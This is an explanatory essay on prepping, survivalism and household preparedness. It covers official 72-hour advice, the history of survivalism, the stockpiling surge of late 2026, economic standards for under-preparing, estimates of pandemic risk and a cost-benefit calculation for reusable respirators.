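# Prepping, survivalism and household preparedness for pandemics and other catastrophes

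## What prepping and survivalism are

Prepping is the practice of storing supplies and learning skills in case of disaster. A prepper might keep several months of food, a way to cook and light the house without mains power, some cash, a radio, and a packed bag by the door. Survivalism, the most thorough form of prepping, involves planning for the collapse of society. The movement took shape in the United States during the Cold War and has since spread to Europe and Australia. For most of that time, outsiders found it funny or slightly alarming. Then, in the autumn of 2026, the British government and the European Commission urged households to prepare for three days without help, and many people bought supplies.

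The hobby of prepping raises a serious question about whether people who are not preppers do too little to prepare, especially for severe pandemics, which are rare but enormously harmful. The terms need defining because newspapers now use "prepping" for everything from a spare torch to a bunker.

### The terms

Preparedness, the broadest of the three terms, means anything a household does before an emergency to reduce the harm it would suffer. Supplies, plans, savings, skills and contacts all count, as does knowing which neighbour has a car. Prepping is preparedness taken well beyond official advice, usually as a continuing practice of rotating stock and keeping up skills. Survivalism is prepping that expects a long breakdown of society and aims at self-sufficiency, often in a remote retreat.

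Nobody has found a sharp line between prepping and ordinary household preparedness. One test is whether people prepare for more than official advice recommends. Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, reports another from Michael Mills, a British-based academic who has studied doomsday prepping for more than a decade. For Mills, prepping typically means getting ready for trouble that lasts weeks or months, sometimes longer. The two tests usually agree, because most governments advise people to plan only for days.

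Stockpiling is building up supplies before a shortage, when buying them deprives nobody, whereas panic buying is a surge of purchases during an emergency that itself empties the shelves. Both can leave a household with the same goods.

A low-probability, high-consequence event is unlikely in any one year but does great harm when it happens. Such an event can still be fairly likely over a lifetime. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year, independent of other years, the chance that it strikes at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Most official advice addresses events more like a two-day power cut, which are much more common and much less harmful.

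### What governments ask of households

The European Union's 72-hour figure dates from March 2025. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) opens with Russia's war against Ukraine, cyberattacks and sabotage. Cyprus Mail's *EU tells the public to hold 72 hours of emergency supplies* (2025) quotes the strategy's action plan, which promised guidelines for a "population self-sufficiency of minimum 72 hours". The Commission presented a new 72-hour guide for citizens on 3 November 2026, according to the Greek news report *Νέος οδηγός επιβίωσης 72 ωρών από την Κομισιόν για τους πολίτες* (iefimerida, 2026). Euronews' *72 hours without help* (2026) explained the guide to readers two weeks later.

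Britain uses the same three days. The government launched a campaign called Be Ready on 22 October 2026, and Ma (2026), in *British households are hoarding emergency supplies*, gives the main items on its checklist:

- three litres of drinking water per person per day
- food that keeps, and needs no cooking or refrigeration
- torches, power banks and a battery or wind-up radio
- first-aid supplies
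- food and water for pets
- cash, in case card payments and cash machines fail

For a family of four, the water alone comes to 36 litres. The Cabinet Office, the department that runs the campaign, told Ingham (2026), in *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch*, that much of the advice had been available since May 2024 and was largely unchanged. It added that many steps cost little or nothing, and that France, Ireland and the Netherlands also advise people to prepare for three days. The publicity changed in October, with radio and social media adverts and more than 500 organisations signed up to pass on the message.

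Sweden's civil-defence brochure, *In Case of Crisis or War* (2024), which the government sent to every household, asks people to be able to manage on their own for at least a week. Norway also asks for a week, and Germany's civil protection office has long recommended supplies for ten days. The United States government advises having supplies for "several days".

These figures are not estimates of how long emergencies last. The UK government's *Get prepared for emergencies*, the page that preceded Be Ready, warned that some emergencies continue for "several days, months, or sometimes even longer". Three days of water will get a household through a burst water main. A pandemic can go on for years, usually without interrupting the water supply, so a household could follow the official advice exactly and still have done little to prepare for one.

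### Four hard cases

A family with two weeks of food at home is the hardest case to classify as preparedness or prepping. That is nearly five times the amount officially recommended in Britain and a few days more than the amount recommended in Germany. It counts as preparedness, because many families who shop once a fortnight keep that much without thinking of disaster, and doing so involves no continuing practice. It would start to look like prepping if the family kept an inventory and began building up to a three-month supply.

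The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints long directed its members to store a year's worth of food, and now advises them to begin with a three-month supply. Judged by quantity, a household with a full year's supply is prepping, although its members may dislike the word and would say they were following their church's advice. They are not survivalists, because they stay in their town, keep their jobs, and may well use the food when one of them is laid off.

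Whether the buyer of a remote retreat is a survivalist depends more on purpose than on quantity. Survivalist writers recommend land with plentiful water and soil fit for crops, more than one tank of petrol from any large city. Someone who buys such a place to live through a long collapse is a survivalist, but someone who buys a similar one nearby for the fishing has a second home, even though it might serve just as well in a collapse.

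Filling a trolley a month before the government announces a lockdown is stockpiling. Doing so on the day of the announcement is not preparedness, because the emergency has begun. It is panic buying if enough other people do the same that afternoon to empty the shelves, even if the buyer is not panicking.

### From fallout shelters to television

American survivalism grew partly out of government policy. During the Cold War, civil defence programmes promoted fallout shelters and trained schoolchildren to duck and cover, and after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 the federal government encouraged households to install their own shelters.

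The private movement that followed worried at least as much about money. In 1967 Harry Browne, a libertarian writer, began giving seminars on how to survive a monetary collapse, and the architect Don Stephens advised the audience on building and equipping a remote retreat. Howard Ruff's *Famine and Survival in America*, published in 1974 during the inflation that followed the oil crisis, gave advice on storing food and holding gold and silver. Kurt Saxon, who claimed to have coined the word "survivalist", started a newsletter in 1975 and warned of "killer caravans" of looters from the cities. Mel Tappan's *Personal Survival Letter*, which began in about 1977, dealt mostly with choosing, supplying and defending retreats. Tappan recommended south-western Oregon because it was upwind of the likely nuclear targets, and later complained that too many doctors and lawyers and too few plumbers had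 moved there.

During the new arms race of the early 1980s, survivalists turned their attention to nuclear war, and Bruce Clayton's *Life After Doomsday* (1980) became a standard text. In the late 1990s they turned to the Year 2000 bug. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and some writers expected power grids and food supplies to fail when the year changed to 2000. Programmers spent years rewriting the code, and the date passed quietly. That is poor evidence of whether the alarm was justified, because the repairs may have prevented serious failures, though sceptics took it as proof that the alarm had been foolish.

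Terrorism, the financial crisis of 2008 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 each drew new people to prepping, and swine flu noticeably raised sales of preparedness books. The National Geographic Channel's *Doomsday Preppers*, which began in 2012, fixed the public image of the prepper as an eccentric with a bunker. That December, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and reports that his mother had been a survivalist made many preppers afraid of public scrutiny. COVID-19 revived interest among people who had never thought of themselves as preppers, many of whom had just seen shoppers strip the supermarkets of toilet paper.

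Preppers' shopping lists have barely changed, even though the disaster they fear has changed about once a decade. This is a reason to stock general supplies rather than ones chosen for a single scenario. It also suggests that demand for prepping depends on public mood at least as much as on any change in the odds of disaster.

### Who preps, and why

Researchers who spent time with preppers found them less dramatic than the stereotype of an armed, right-wing American man who is certain that the end is coming and looks forward to it.

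The sociologist Richard Mitchell spent years attending the meetings and camps of American survivalists, some of them on the far right, and described them in *Dancing at Armageddon* (2002). On his account, they were drawn by the chance to imagine and make things. They worked out scenarios in which their own skills would matter, in an economy that otherwise gave them little to invent or decide. He did not find them paralysed by fear. If he is right, some prepping is closer to a craft than to a calculation about risk, and how widespread it is is weak evidence of how dangerous the world is.

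Mills, who has interviewed American preppers, puts more weight on uncertainty. Cold War survivalists often focused on one catastrophe, but Mills told Walker that modern preppers worry about terrorism, climate disasters, hostile states and new technologies together, and that few are convinced any particular apocalypse is coming. The stereotype is partly right about politics. Mills describes the movement as historically right-leaning, with fears that rose under Presidents Obama and Biden and eased among some preppers after Donald Trump won in 2016. The risk of an earthquake or a pandemic did not fall with that election, so partisanship must explain part of the pattern.

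In Europe, Norah Campbell, Gary Sinclair and Sarah Browne read and joined online forums and interviewed self-described preppers at length. They write in SBS's *We spoke to survivalists prepping for disaster* that the interviewees often traced their prepping to a turning point such as an illness, a spell of unemployment or seeing a financial collapse up close. The interviewees worried more about power cuts and lost pensions than about nuclear fallout. They saw American prepping as political, religious, weaponised and misogynistic, and resented its effect on their own reputation. They prized common sense, and one always carried two or three bin bags to make a shelter anywhere.

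In small emergencies, the preppers pictured themselves helping the neighbours who had laughed at them. In a serious collapse, the researchers gathered, they expected everyone to look out for themselves and neighbours to become the biggest threat.

These studies probably miss the most secretive preppers, who may also be the most extreme. The forums that Campbell, Sinclair and Browne read were full of warnings to journalists to keep out, and people who do agree to talk to a researcher want to seem reasonable. Such fieldwork can show that the stereotype fits many preppers badly, but not what proportion it fits.

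### The buying surge of November 2026

The surge started in late October, before the technical failures that were later seen as its main cause. Days after the British launch, Fox News reported a Pentagon plan for major military bases to run for at least 90 days without outside support. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) describes how this became an online rumour of a 90-day blackout across the United States. There was also a wave of hacking in Europe and America in October. Then, in mid-November, a Microsoft outage, a banking failure and a nationwide grounding of flights came within days of each other. American officials said the incidents were not connected. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that conspiracy theories about them circulated in English, French and Russian.

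The largest reported sales increases come from the sellers themselves. Survival Frog, an American retailer of emergency food and radios, told Lotz that its sales between 27 October and 16 November were up 450 per cent on the preceding weeks, and that most recent buyers were new customers. Its founder attributed the rise to the British, EU and Pentagon announcements. The percentage has no dollar baseline, and a small specialist shop can multiply its sales with a modest number of orders.

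*When all this end-of-the-world stuff starts to pick up* (Fore, 2026) reports that comparable sales at Costco, the warehouse chain, grew 8.1 per cent in the last week of October, against a usual 6 to 7 per cent, as customers bought water, tinned goods, batteries and generators. Net sales for November reached $26.45 billion, the company's highest four-week total, and comparable American sales excluding petrol rose 8.7 per cent. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, attributed the growth to panic buying and counted 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website as sold out. Costco said the buying was "seemingly in response to a variety of concerns on social media". Costco grows every year and often breaks records, so the November total is less dramatic than it sounds. Only roughly two percentage points of the growth need explaining. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday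 pantries as tech outages cause jitters* describes a similar surge in purchases of emergency staples at Walmart.

British evidence is better, because some of it comes from people who don't sell the goods. The market research firm Worldpanel found that in the ten days after the Be Ready launch, sales of bottled water rose 67 per cent, hand sanitiser 83 per cent and tinned and jarred food 37 per cent. The supermarket Iceland's own figure for tinned food was similar, a rise of 40 per cent, according to *Tinned food sales up 40 per cent at Iceland after stock-up call* (Ingham, 2026). About 400,000 extra people a day bought tinned meat, but the typical purchase stayed at 500 grams, and Worldpanel concluded that this "wasn't panic buying". When a great many people each buy a little extra while the shelves are still full, they are stockpiling in the strict sense. It is less clear whether buying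 generators from Costco counts.

Official statistics show less sign of stockpiling. The volume of goods sold by British shops rose 0.7 per cent in October, and by 0.8 per cent in food stores. The Office for National Statistics said supermarkets credited the campaign for higher sales of long-life food, but sales at clothing and footwear stores, which stockpiling is unlikely to explain, rose by 1.5 per cent. Cash withdrawals rose more sharply. Ma reports from Bank of England data that Britons hoarded up to £700 million of extra cash in five weeks, with withdrawals at about twice the pace of the previous three years. The Bank did not give a reason for the increase. YouGov's poll *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile* found that almost a quarter of the public had bought items for a stockpile in the past month.

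President Trump said Americans had no need to stock up because the country was "in good shape". When friends asked Vice President JD Vance whether they should build a bunker or store food and water, he said no. The federal government still advised people to keep several days of food and water.

Mills described what people were doing as "lightweight versions" of traditional prepping. Most of it didn't go even that far, because storing three days of supplies at the government's suggestion is ordinary preparedness. The embarrassment about prepping had faded, though. Diaz (2026), in *Being a prepper once came with a stigma*, found people online turning to preppers to learn self-reliance. By early December the rush at Costco appeared to have died down.

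## What it would mean to under-prepare

A household with no torch, spare water or mask is unprepared, but it hasn't necessarily prepared too little, because nobody can prepare for everything and some preparations aren't worth making. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *Disasters*, guesses that fewer than one person in twenty would have enough food, water and other necessities to get through a natural disaster that took two weeks to put right. Even if he is right, the rest are under-prepared only if they ought to have two weeks' supplies.

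Official checklists can't settle what people ought to have. Germany recommends ten days of supplies and Britain three, and both can hardly be right for similar families facing similar risks. A government may also choose its figure partly based on what the public will accept. Anyone who says that people under-prepare needs a standard for how much is enough and a reason for it.

### Three standards

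Under the expected-cost standard, which is the simplest, a household should take a measure when the harm it would avoid, multiplied by the probability of that harm, exceeds the measure's cost. Two people who agree on the probability, the harm and the cost will get the same answer. The standard's weakness is that it treats a pound as worth the same to a poor household as to a rich one.

Another standard is what the person would choose if they knew the odds and what each measure achieves. A couple who understand the risk and would still rather have the cupboard space are not under-preparing by this standard. It is harder to apply to people who don't know the odds. People often fail to insure against rare, large losses even at favourable prices, and Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest in *Neglecting Disaster* that the effort of finding out the true probability can be enough to put them off.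 The people in their model are acting reasonably, but some of them would buy insurance if they were told the odds. Whether they under-prepare depends on whether the effort of finding out counts as a good reason for not knowing. If it does, a leaflet giving the odds can turn a reasonable omission into a mistake, even though the risk hasn't changed.

A household under-prepares if it does less than it would have chosen to do before the disaster, had it known the facts about the risk. Regret afterward doesn't show what that choice would have been, because people now know that the disaster happened. People who have just been through an earthquake wish they had stored water, much as people who see the lottery results wish they had picked those numbers.

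The social standard includes effects on other people. A mask that keeps its wearer from catching a disease also keeps the wearer from passing it on. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) modelled protection against risks that people can pass to one another, and found that people who cannot coordinate invest too little in it because part of the benefit goes to others. So everyone could do what was best for themselves and still under-prepare by this standard.

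Effects on others can also count against a measure. In the early weeks of COVID-19, MIT Technology Review described the argument that stockpiling masks is antisocial, especially in a panic, because health workers need them more. Salanié and Treich (2020), in *Public and private incentives for self-protection*, write that people who feel safer in masks may go out more often, which raises everyone's risk of infection and offsets some of the masks' benefit.

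### The formula

On the expected-cost standard, a measure is worth buying when

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ > purchase + storage + upkeep

Each p is the probability that one scenario, such as a long power cut or a severe pandemic, happens while the measure is still usable. Each h is the harm that the measure would avoid in that scenario, which is usually much less than the total harm. In a pandemic, for example, a family might lose its income, a year of schooling and a grandparent, and stored rice would not restore any of them.

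Preparing for a single scenario is worthwhile if the harm avoided would exceed the cost divided by the probability. Kaufman puts the lifetime chance of needing the water in the family basement at perhaps 2 per cent. At those odds, $30 of stored water is worth having if it would avoid more than $1,500 of harm, and two weeks without water would easily do a family that much harm. Kaufman adds that it matters a lot whether the chance is 2 per cent or 0.0002 per cent. At 0.0002 per cent, the same water would have to avoid more than $15 million of harm.

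Some of the harm is death, so the formula has to include a dollar value for it. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will spend, per death avoided, on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,400 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they spend $14 million and can expect one fewer death. The US Department of Transportation uses about that figure, and Kaufman uses the department's figure to value a mask in *You Should Get a Reusable Mask*.

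The cost of preparing should not include money that a household can get back, as the computer-security researcher who writes as lcamtuf (2015) points out in an online guide to preparedness. Tinned food that a family later eats takes up shelf space but adds little expense, whereas the price of a ballistic vest is lost if nobody ever shoots at the owner. The researcher also recommends thinking about broad outcomes instead of listing every possible cause. People who lose their jobs need rent money whether the cause was a pandemic or a quarrel with the boss. Savings and water do well in the formula because they help in many scenarios, and the small probabilities add up.

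### Self-insurance and self-protection

Spending on safety can make a loss smaller if it happens, which is called self-insurance, or make it less likely to happen, which is called self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) was the first paper to analyse the two together. Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later research, *Prevention and precaution*, classes sprinklers and seat belts as self-insurance and stronger locks as self-protection. Good brakes are both, because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

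How a measure should be classed depends on the loss being considered. A household can do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic from starting, so if the loss is the pandemic itself, all its stored supplies are self-insurance. It is more useful to consider the particular harms a household might suffer.

- **Food** is self-insurance against hunger. In a pandemic it is also self-protection against infection, because a family with a full larder can make fewer trips to the shops.
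- **Masks** are self-protection against infection.
- **Savings** are self-insurance against lost wages. They can also be self-protection, if they let someone stay at home when colleagues are coughing.
- **Moving house** is usually self-protection against a local danger. Leaving a flood plain makes a flooded living room much less likely and does nothing about influenza. Moving next door to a sister who would bring soup is closer to self-insurance.

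Ehrlich and Becker found that bought insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people want more of one when the price of the other rises. For the same reason, a household that can rely on other help, such as sick pay and food deliveries, can reasonably store less. Self-protection is harder to replace, particularly for health. Cook and Graham extended the theory to goods with no market substitute and concluded that a rational person typically would not insure them fully. Insurance can pay for a new roof but can't replace damaged lungs, so there is more reason to avoid the infection in the first place.

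### Risk aversion and tight budgets

In the basic formula, a certain loss of £100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing £10,000 count equally. Most people mind the gamble more, because losing their last few thousand pounds would be worse than losing the first few thousand. Someone who has £20,000 and finds every halving of their wealth equally bad would pay up to about £138 to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing half of it, although the expected loss is only £100. If they stood to lose nine-tenths, the expected loss would be £180 and they would pay up to about £455. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for preparing for ruin much more than the case for preparing for small losses, such as a freezer of spoiled food.

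Courbage and colleagues report that greater risk aversion always increases the best amount of self-insurance in the standard model, which assumes one possible loss and a measure that is certain to work. The effect on self-protection is less clear, because self-protection can make the worst outcome slightly worse. Someone who buys a lock and is burgled anyway ends up poorer than if they had bought nothing. For rare losses, including severe pandemics, risk aversion still tends to favour self-protection. Unreliable self-insurance has the same drawback as the lock, so a very cautious person might sensibly spend less than a bolder one on a generator that may not start.

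Tight budgets have the opposite effect. In *Financing Insurance*, Rampini and Viswanathan (2018) note that people pay insurance premiums before they suffer any loss. This makes insurance a kind of saving, so households short of money may rationally insure less or not at all. In their model, cover rises with wealth and income. They cite evidence that Americans whose incomes fall are more likely to let their life insurance lapse.

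Households also pay for emergency supplies before they need them, which costs the most for those in debt. A £100 purchase on a credit card that charges 30 per cent a year, left unpaid for ten years, becomes a debt of nearly £1,400. Under the formula, supplies that are easily worth buying out of savings might not be worth buying on that card.

### Three households

A renter with no savings might consider buying masks and other protective equipment, which the online guide *Personal Pandemic Preparedness* prices at about $120 to $180 per person. The purchase may well pass the expected-cost standard, since the renter would pay the same as anyone else for the same protection, but it could easily fail by the renter's own informed preferences. Keeping $150 in a bank account instead would help with a late wage, a broken phone or a pandemic lay-off, at least one of which is likely within a year. lcamtuf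 recommends building up savings first and admits having no advice for households well below the median income, which may have nothing to set aside.

The answer could change again under the social standard. If the renter works in a shop or a care home, a good mask would protect many other people too. Society might be better off if the renter had one, even though the renter is right not to buy it, and the sensible response would be for someone else to pay. Calling the renter under-prepared in this sense is not a criticism. Filling some old bottles with tap water costs almost nothing and meets all three standards.

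A wealthy family has no such excuse. As people get richer, they will pay more to reduce their risk of death by a given amount, so by its own preferences the family should probably buy masks, air filters and anything else that offers decent protection. It has less need to self-insure against financial losses, because it can absorb them. Kaufman observes that even people with time and money to spare have generally not thought through simple preparations. If a wealthy family hasn't made preparations whose cost is trivial, it has more likely never considered them than decided against them, and in that case it is under-prepared by its own standard.

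The family might also buy a remote retreat. That could suit its preferences, and might even pass the expected-cost standard if the value of a statistical life rose with wealth. Governments generally use one figure for everybody, which avoids the conclusion that a rich person's mask is worth more than a poor person's. By that figure, the retreat looks like a very expensive way to protect four people.

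An infirm person living alone has more to gain from preparing but also finds it harder. They are more likely to die if infected and less able to queue for water, so medicines, stored water and a reliable visitor would avoid more harm. However, three days' water weighs nine kilograms, and a mask that is hard to breathe through may be no use to someone with bad lungs. They may also be unable to check dates and change batteries.

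The value of a longer life is harder to settle here than in the other two cases. A commenter on *You Should Get a Reusable Mask* points out that a mask saves only the years a person has left, not a whole life. Another replied that this probably changes little unless few years remain. An infirm person may have few left. Counted in years, saving someone with five left is worth an eighth as much as saving someone with forty, but the person with five would still gain more from the mask if the disease were more than eight times as likely to kill them. The theory of how much such a person would pay for safety is also unsettled. Courbage and colleagues describe a "dead-anyway effect", in which people at high risk of death will pay more for safety because money is little use to them dead. They also report that people will pay less when they face other dangers that the purchase would not reduce.

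Judged by their own preferences, the person may simply be better off spending the money on a warm house this winter. By the social standard, the best measure may be one they cannot take alone, such as arranging for a neighbour to call.

### The argument in four premises

Kaufman's case for storing water is that the chance of needing it is small but real, that it would help enormously, that it is cheap and that hardly anyone has done it. Applied to pandemics, the argument runs as follows:

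1. Severe pandemics are likely enough to be worth preparing for.
2. Measures that a household can take would reduce the harm it suffers.
3. Those measures are cheap for what they do.
4. Most households lack them.

Therefore, most households under-prepare.

Refuting the first premise would take good evidence that severe pandemics are so rare, or that medicine now limits them so well, that preparing costs more than the harm a household could avoid multiplied by the probability of a pandemic. A run of quiet years would not be enough, because a 1 per cent annual risk usually produces long gaps between pandemics. A probability too low to justify a bunker may still justify a box of masks, so nobody can judge this premise without some idea of the third.

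The second premise would be weakened if households with supplies and masks fared no better than similar households without them. The households need to be similar because people who prepare may also be richer or healthier. Masks that work perfectly in a laboratory could still show no benefit in this comparison if people took them off at dinner with infected relatives, or went out so much more that they cancelled the protection.

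The third premise would fail if storage, upkeep and time pushed the real cost above the benefit. It would also be much weaker if the same money did more good elsewhere, most obviously in savings.

Surveys can test the fourth premise, especially if surveyors check people's cupboards instead of asking what is in them. Kaufman's figure of one in twenty is a guess. Scientific American published a more generous guess, that the usual pantry holds enough food for "maybe a week or two", although its contributor thought this insufficient. Both guesses could be right, because Kaufman was considering more than food.

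Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if enough of the households that lack a measure would benefit from it. Suppose masks are worth buying for 60 per cent of households and 60 per cent have none. The overlap could be as small as 20 per cent, if masks are not worth buying for most of the households without them. If 95 per cent have none, at least 55 per cent of households lack masks they ought to have, and the conclusion follows.

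A household could also be under-prepared in one way and over-prepared in another, with too few masks and too much tinned food. *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide to prepare yourself*, an online post about which preparations are worth their cost, notes that stores of food and warm blankets did little for the victims of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, most of whom died of drowning or injuries. The same food could be valuable in a pandemic, when going out is dangerous, so each measure needs its own calculation.

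## How likely a severe pandemic is, and what a household gains by preparing

Only two respiratory pandemics since 1900 have killed more than ten million people, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Two events are too few to estimate their frequency reliably, so some researchers have looked further back in history and others have simulated outbreaks on computers.

### How often severe pandemics happen

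*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) lists 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, stopping there to exclude diseases that modern vaccines and drugs brought under control. It gives death tolls and durations for 182 of them, and measures each one's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. One curve fitted all the diseases, with the probability of an epidemic falling slowly as intensity rises. Among the largest epidemics, one twice as intense is only about 40 per cent less likely.

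Turning the curve into a yearly chance also requires the number of epidemics that start each year, which varied ninefold over the record. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza comes about once in 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59. The paper's summary gives a 38 per cent chance of living through a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in a lifetime, which the team took to be 100 years. For that figure, the team used a death rate eight times COVID's, to allow for deaths that lockdowns and quarantine prevented. At COVID's actual death rate, the chance is 82 per cent.

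Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated next year 100,000 times for *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, which began as a 2023 working paper at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. They drew the properties of imaginary pathogens from probability distributions and used a model of the world's population and travel to work out how they would spread. Respiratory epidemics kill 2.5 million people in the average simulated year, but many years have almost no deaths from them. Outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4 per cent of the total and cause 68 per cent of the deaths.

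Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic that kills at least as many people as COVID did at 2 to 3 per cent a year. Ginkgo Biosecurity, whose simulations they used, points out that even 2 per cent a year comes to 78 per cent over 75 years. In the simulations, the range of 2 to 3 per cent fits a toll of about 22 to 35 million, which is closer to the true number of COVID deaths than to the 6.5 million or so that governments had reported by the end of 2022. Lessler and Metcalf (2026), in *Will there be a warning for the next pandemic?*, put the true number at more than 27 million. The simulations give a pandemic of more than 8 million deaths a higher chance, 4.5 per cent a year.

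Fortune (2023) reported that Airfinity, a London disease-forecasting company, put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033 at 27.5 per cent. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic, in which up to half the population has symptoms, at 5 to 25 per cent within five years. The band is wide because officials score likelihood on a five-point scale. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which scores risks in a similar way using past events, expert judgement and modelling, counts four influenza pandemics in the last hundred years. That would imply about an 18 per cent chance of another within five years. Most influenza pandemics have been far milder than the government's scenario, so a likelihood near the bottom of its band seems more plausible than one near the top.

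The table puts these estimates on one scale, assuming that the chance is the same every year.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as COVID-19 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Marani and colleagues | Eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 0.5% | 21% |
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | 12% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least COVID's death toll | 2–3% | 64–78% |
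| Madhav and colleagues | At least 100 million deaths | 0.6% | 26% |
| Airfinity, in Fortune | As deadly as COVID-19 | 3.2% | 80% |
| UK government | Catastrophic pandemic | 1–5.6% | 40–94% |

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Marani and colleagues measure deaths per year, so a pandemic that lasts five years ranks below one that kills the same number in two. Their curve also describes epidemics that occurred without modern medicine, whereas the simulations include vaccines and other countermeasures.

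The two methods give similar estimates for a disaster on the scale of 1918. Three years at the 1918 death rate would kill about 1.7 per cent of humanity, or some 130 million people today. The simulations put the annual chance of a pandemic that large at between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, and the historical curve puts it at 0.25 per cent. Both estimates are uncertain. Madhav and colleagues' confidence intervals cover only the sampling of their simulated years, and they admit that in a truly massive pandemic, drastic government action could make the outcome much better than their model predicts, or social collapse could make it much worse.

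### Whether the risk is rising

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that tracks readiness for health emergencies, reports in *A World on the Edge* (2026) that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging. Madhav and colleagues assume a constant risk in their long-range figures but think it is probably growing because of deforestation, travel and closer contact with animals. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, a pandemic like that of 1918 would come every 127 years instead of every 400.

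Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, checked the citations behind claims about how often new diseases emerge and found many of them weak. One influential article says that diseases are emerging at an unprecedented rate, but cites a study in which outbreaks peaked in the 1980s and then declined. Another says that two new viruses a year have jumped to humans for a century, but its source counted the viruses that scientists had discovered. Better laboratories find more outbreaks even if no more occur. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an online analysis of historical deaths, reports a downward trend in epidemic deaths.

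Bell and colleagues make a good case against treating growth in the risk as established fact, but their argument does little to lower its starting level. In the same online analysis, events that kill at least 0.1 per cent of the world's people account for 94 per cent of expected epidemic deaths. Small outbreaks therefore add little to the total, and a count of outbreaks is a poor guide to how often the large events happen. Madhav and colleagues leave out laboratory accidents and deliberate release, which can only add to the risk.

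### The mask calculation

Kaufman applies these odds to a single purchase, an elastomeric respirator, which is a reusable rubber or silicone face mask with replaceable filters. The calculation runs as follows:

1. COVID-19 killed about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and the 1918 influenza about 2.5 per cent. Spread over the years since 1918, that is roughly a 0.02 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic each year.
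2. An unused mask keeps for at least ten years, and over ten years the chance of dying is about 0.2 per cent.
3. If wearing the mask halves that chance, owning one removes 0.1 percentage points of risk.
4. At $14 million per death avoided, the benefit is 0.001 × $14 million, or $14,000.

Kaufman puts the price of a good mask at $30 to $60. By the formula in the previous section, the benefit is more than 200 times the cost, and Kaufman notes that even a benefit a hundred times smaller, $140, would justify buying one.

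The yearly risk agrees well with the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, who estimate 2.2 deaths per 10,000 Americans in an average year, or 0.022 per cent. It is also consistent with British planning figures. An earlier Cabinet Office register envisaged up to 840,000 deaths, about 1.25 per cent of the population, in a pandemic that nobody managed to slow. Combined with the odds in the 2026 guide, that gives a yearly risk of 0.013 to 0.07 per cent, which is probably an overestimate because governments would try to slow a real pandemic.

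This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates all draw on the same few pandemics. In Kaufman's estimate, the 1918 pandemic accounts for more than nine-tenths of the risk. Many of its victims died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could not yet treat with antibiotics. If nothing like 1918 can happen again, the yearly risk is about 0.002 per cent, and the benefit of the mask falls to $1,400.

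### How well respirators protect in ordinary use

An N95, the standard American disposable respirator, stops at least 95 per cent of airborne particles, and the P100 filters that fit a reusable mask stop almost all of them. Most of the particles a wearer inhales leak in around the edges, and a beard or a mask of the wrong size breaks the seal. American workplace regulators assume that a half-face respirator, disposable or reusable, cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth, and only if the employer has tested the fit.

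How long people wear a respirator matters as much as how well it filters. The filters are rated to remove more than 99 per cent of particles, but Kaufman assumes that a respirator would only halve the risk, because people would not use it perfectly over the months or years that a pandemic can last. Discomfort may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since one reader of Kaufman's post, whose team works in attics, reported wearing the same model for many hours a day. Kaufman expects the filters to last at least six months in ordinary surroundings before dust clogs them.

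Wearing a mask for work is easier, though, because attic workers can take theirs off when they go home. In a pandemic, people might also need masks at home, where an infected relative would be closest.

In a rough model, a person without a mask has a 60 per cent chance of infection during the pandemic, a respirator cuts the virus they inhale to a tenth while they wear it, and the risk at each moment is proportional to the amount inhaled. To halve their chance of infection, as Kaufman assumes, the person must wear the respirator through about two-thirds of their exposure. Wearing it for half reduces the chance by 34 per cent, and for a quarter by only 15 per cent. Someone who lives alone and works from home could easily manage two-thirds by wearing it in shops and on buses, but a parent of small children probably could not. Kaufman's assumption is reasonable for a determined wearer and generous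 for most other people. Even a 15 per cent reduction gives a benefit of about $4,300.

### Changing the other inputs

The simulations give a yearly risk of 0.89 deaths per 10,000 for people aged 10 to 19, about 3 for adults under 60, 6.9 for those aged 60 to 79 and 15 for those over 80. The average for all ages is 3.2, so a teenager's benefit would be a little over a quarter of Kaufman's figure and an 80-year-old's nearly five times as large, without adjusting for the years each has left. These risks are averages over many simulated diseases. COVID-19 killed mainly the old, whereas the 1918 influenza killed many young adults. If a 30-year-old faced a twentieth of the average risk in the next pandemic, the mask would be worth $700 to them. Babies under one have a higher risk than adults under 60, but respirators do not fit them.

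Buying masks in advance helps only if the household would be unable to buy them when it needs them. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it could still buy them then, the benefit of buying now falls to $1,400.

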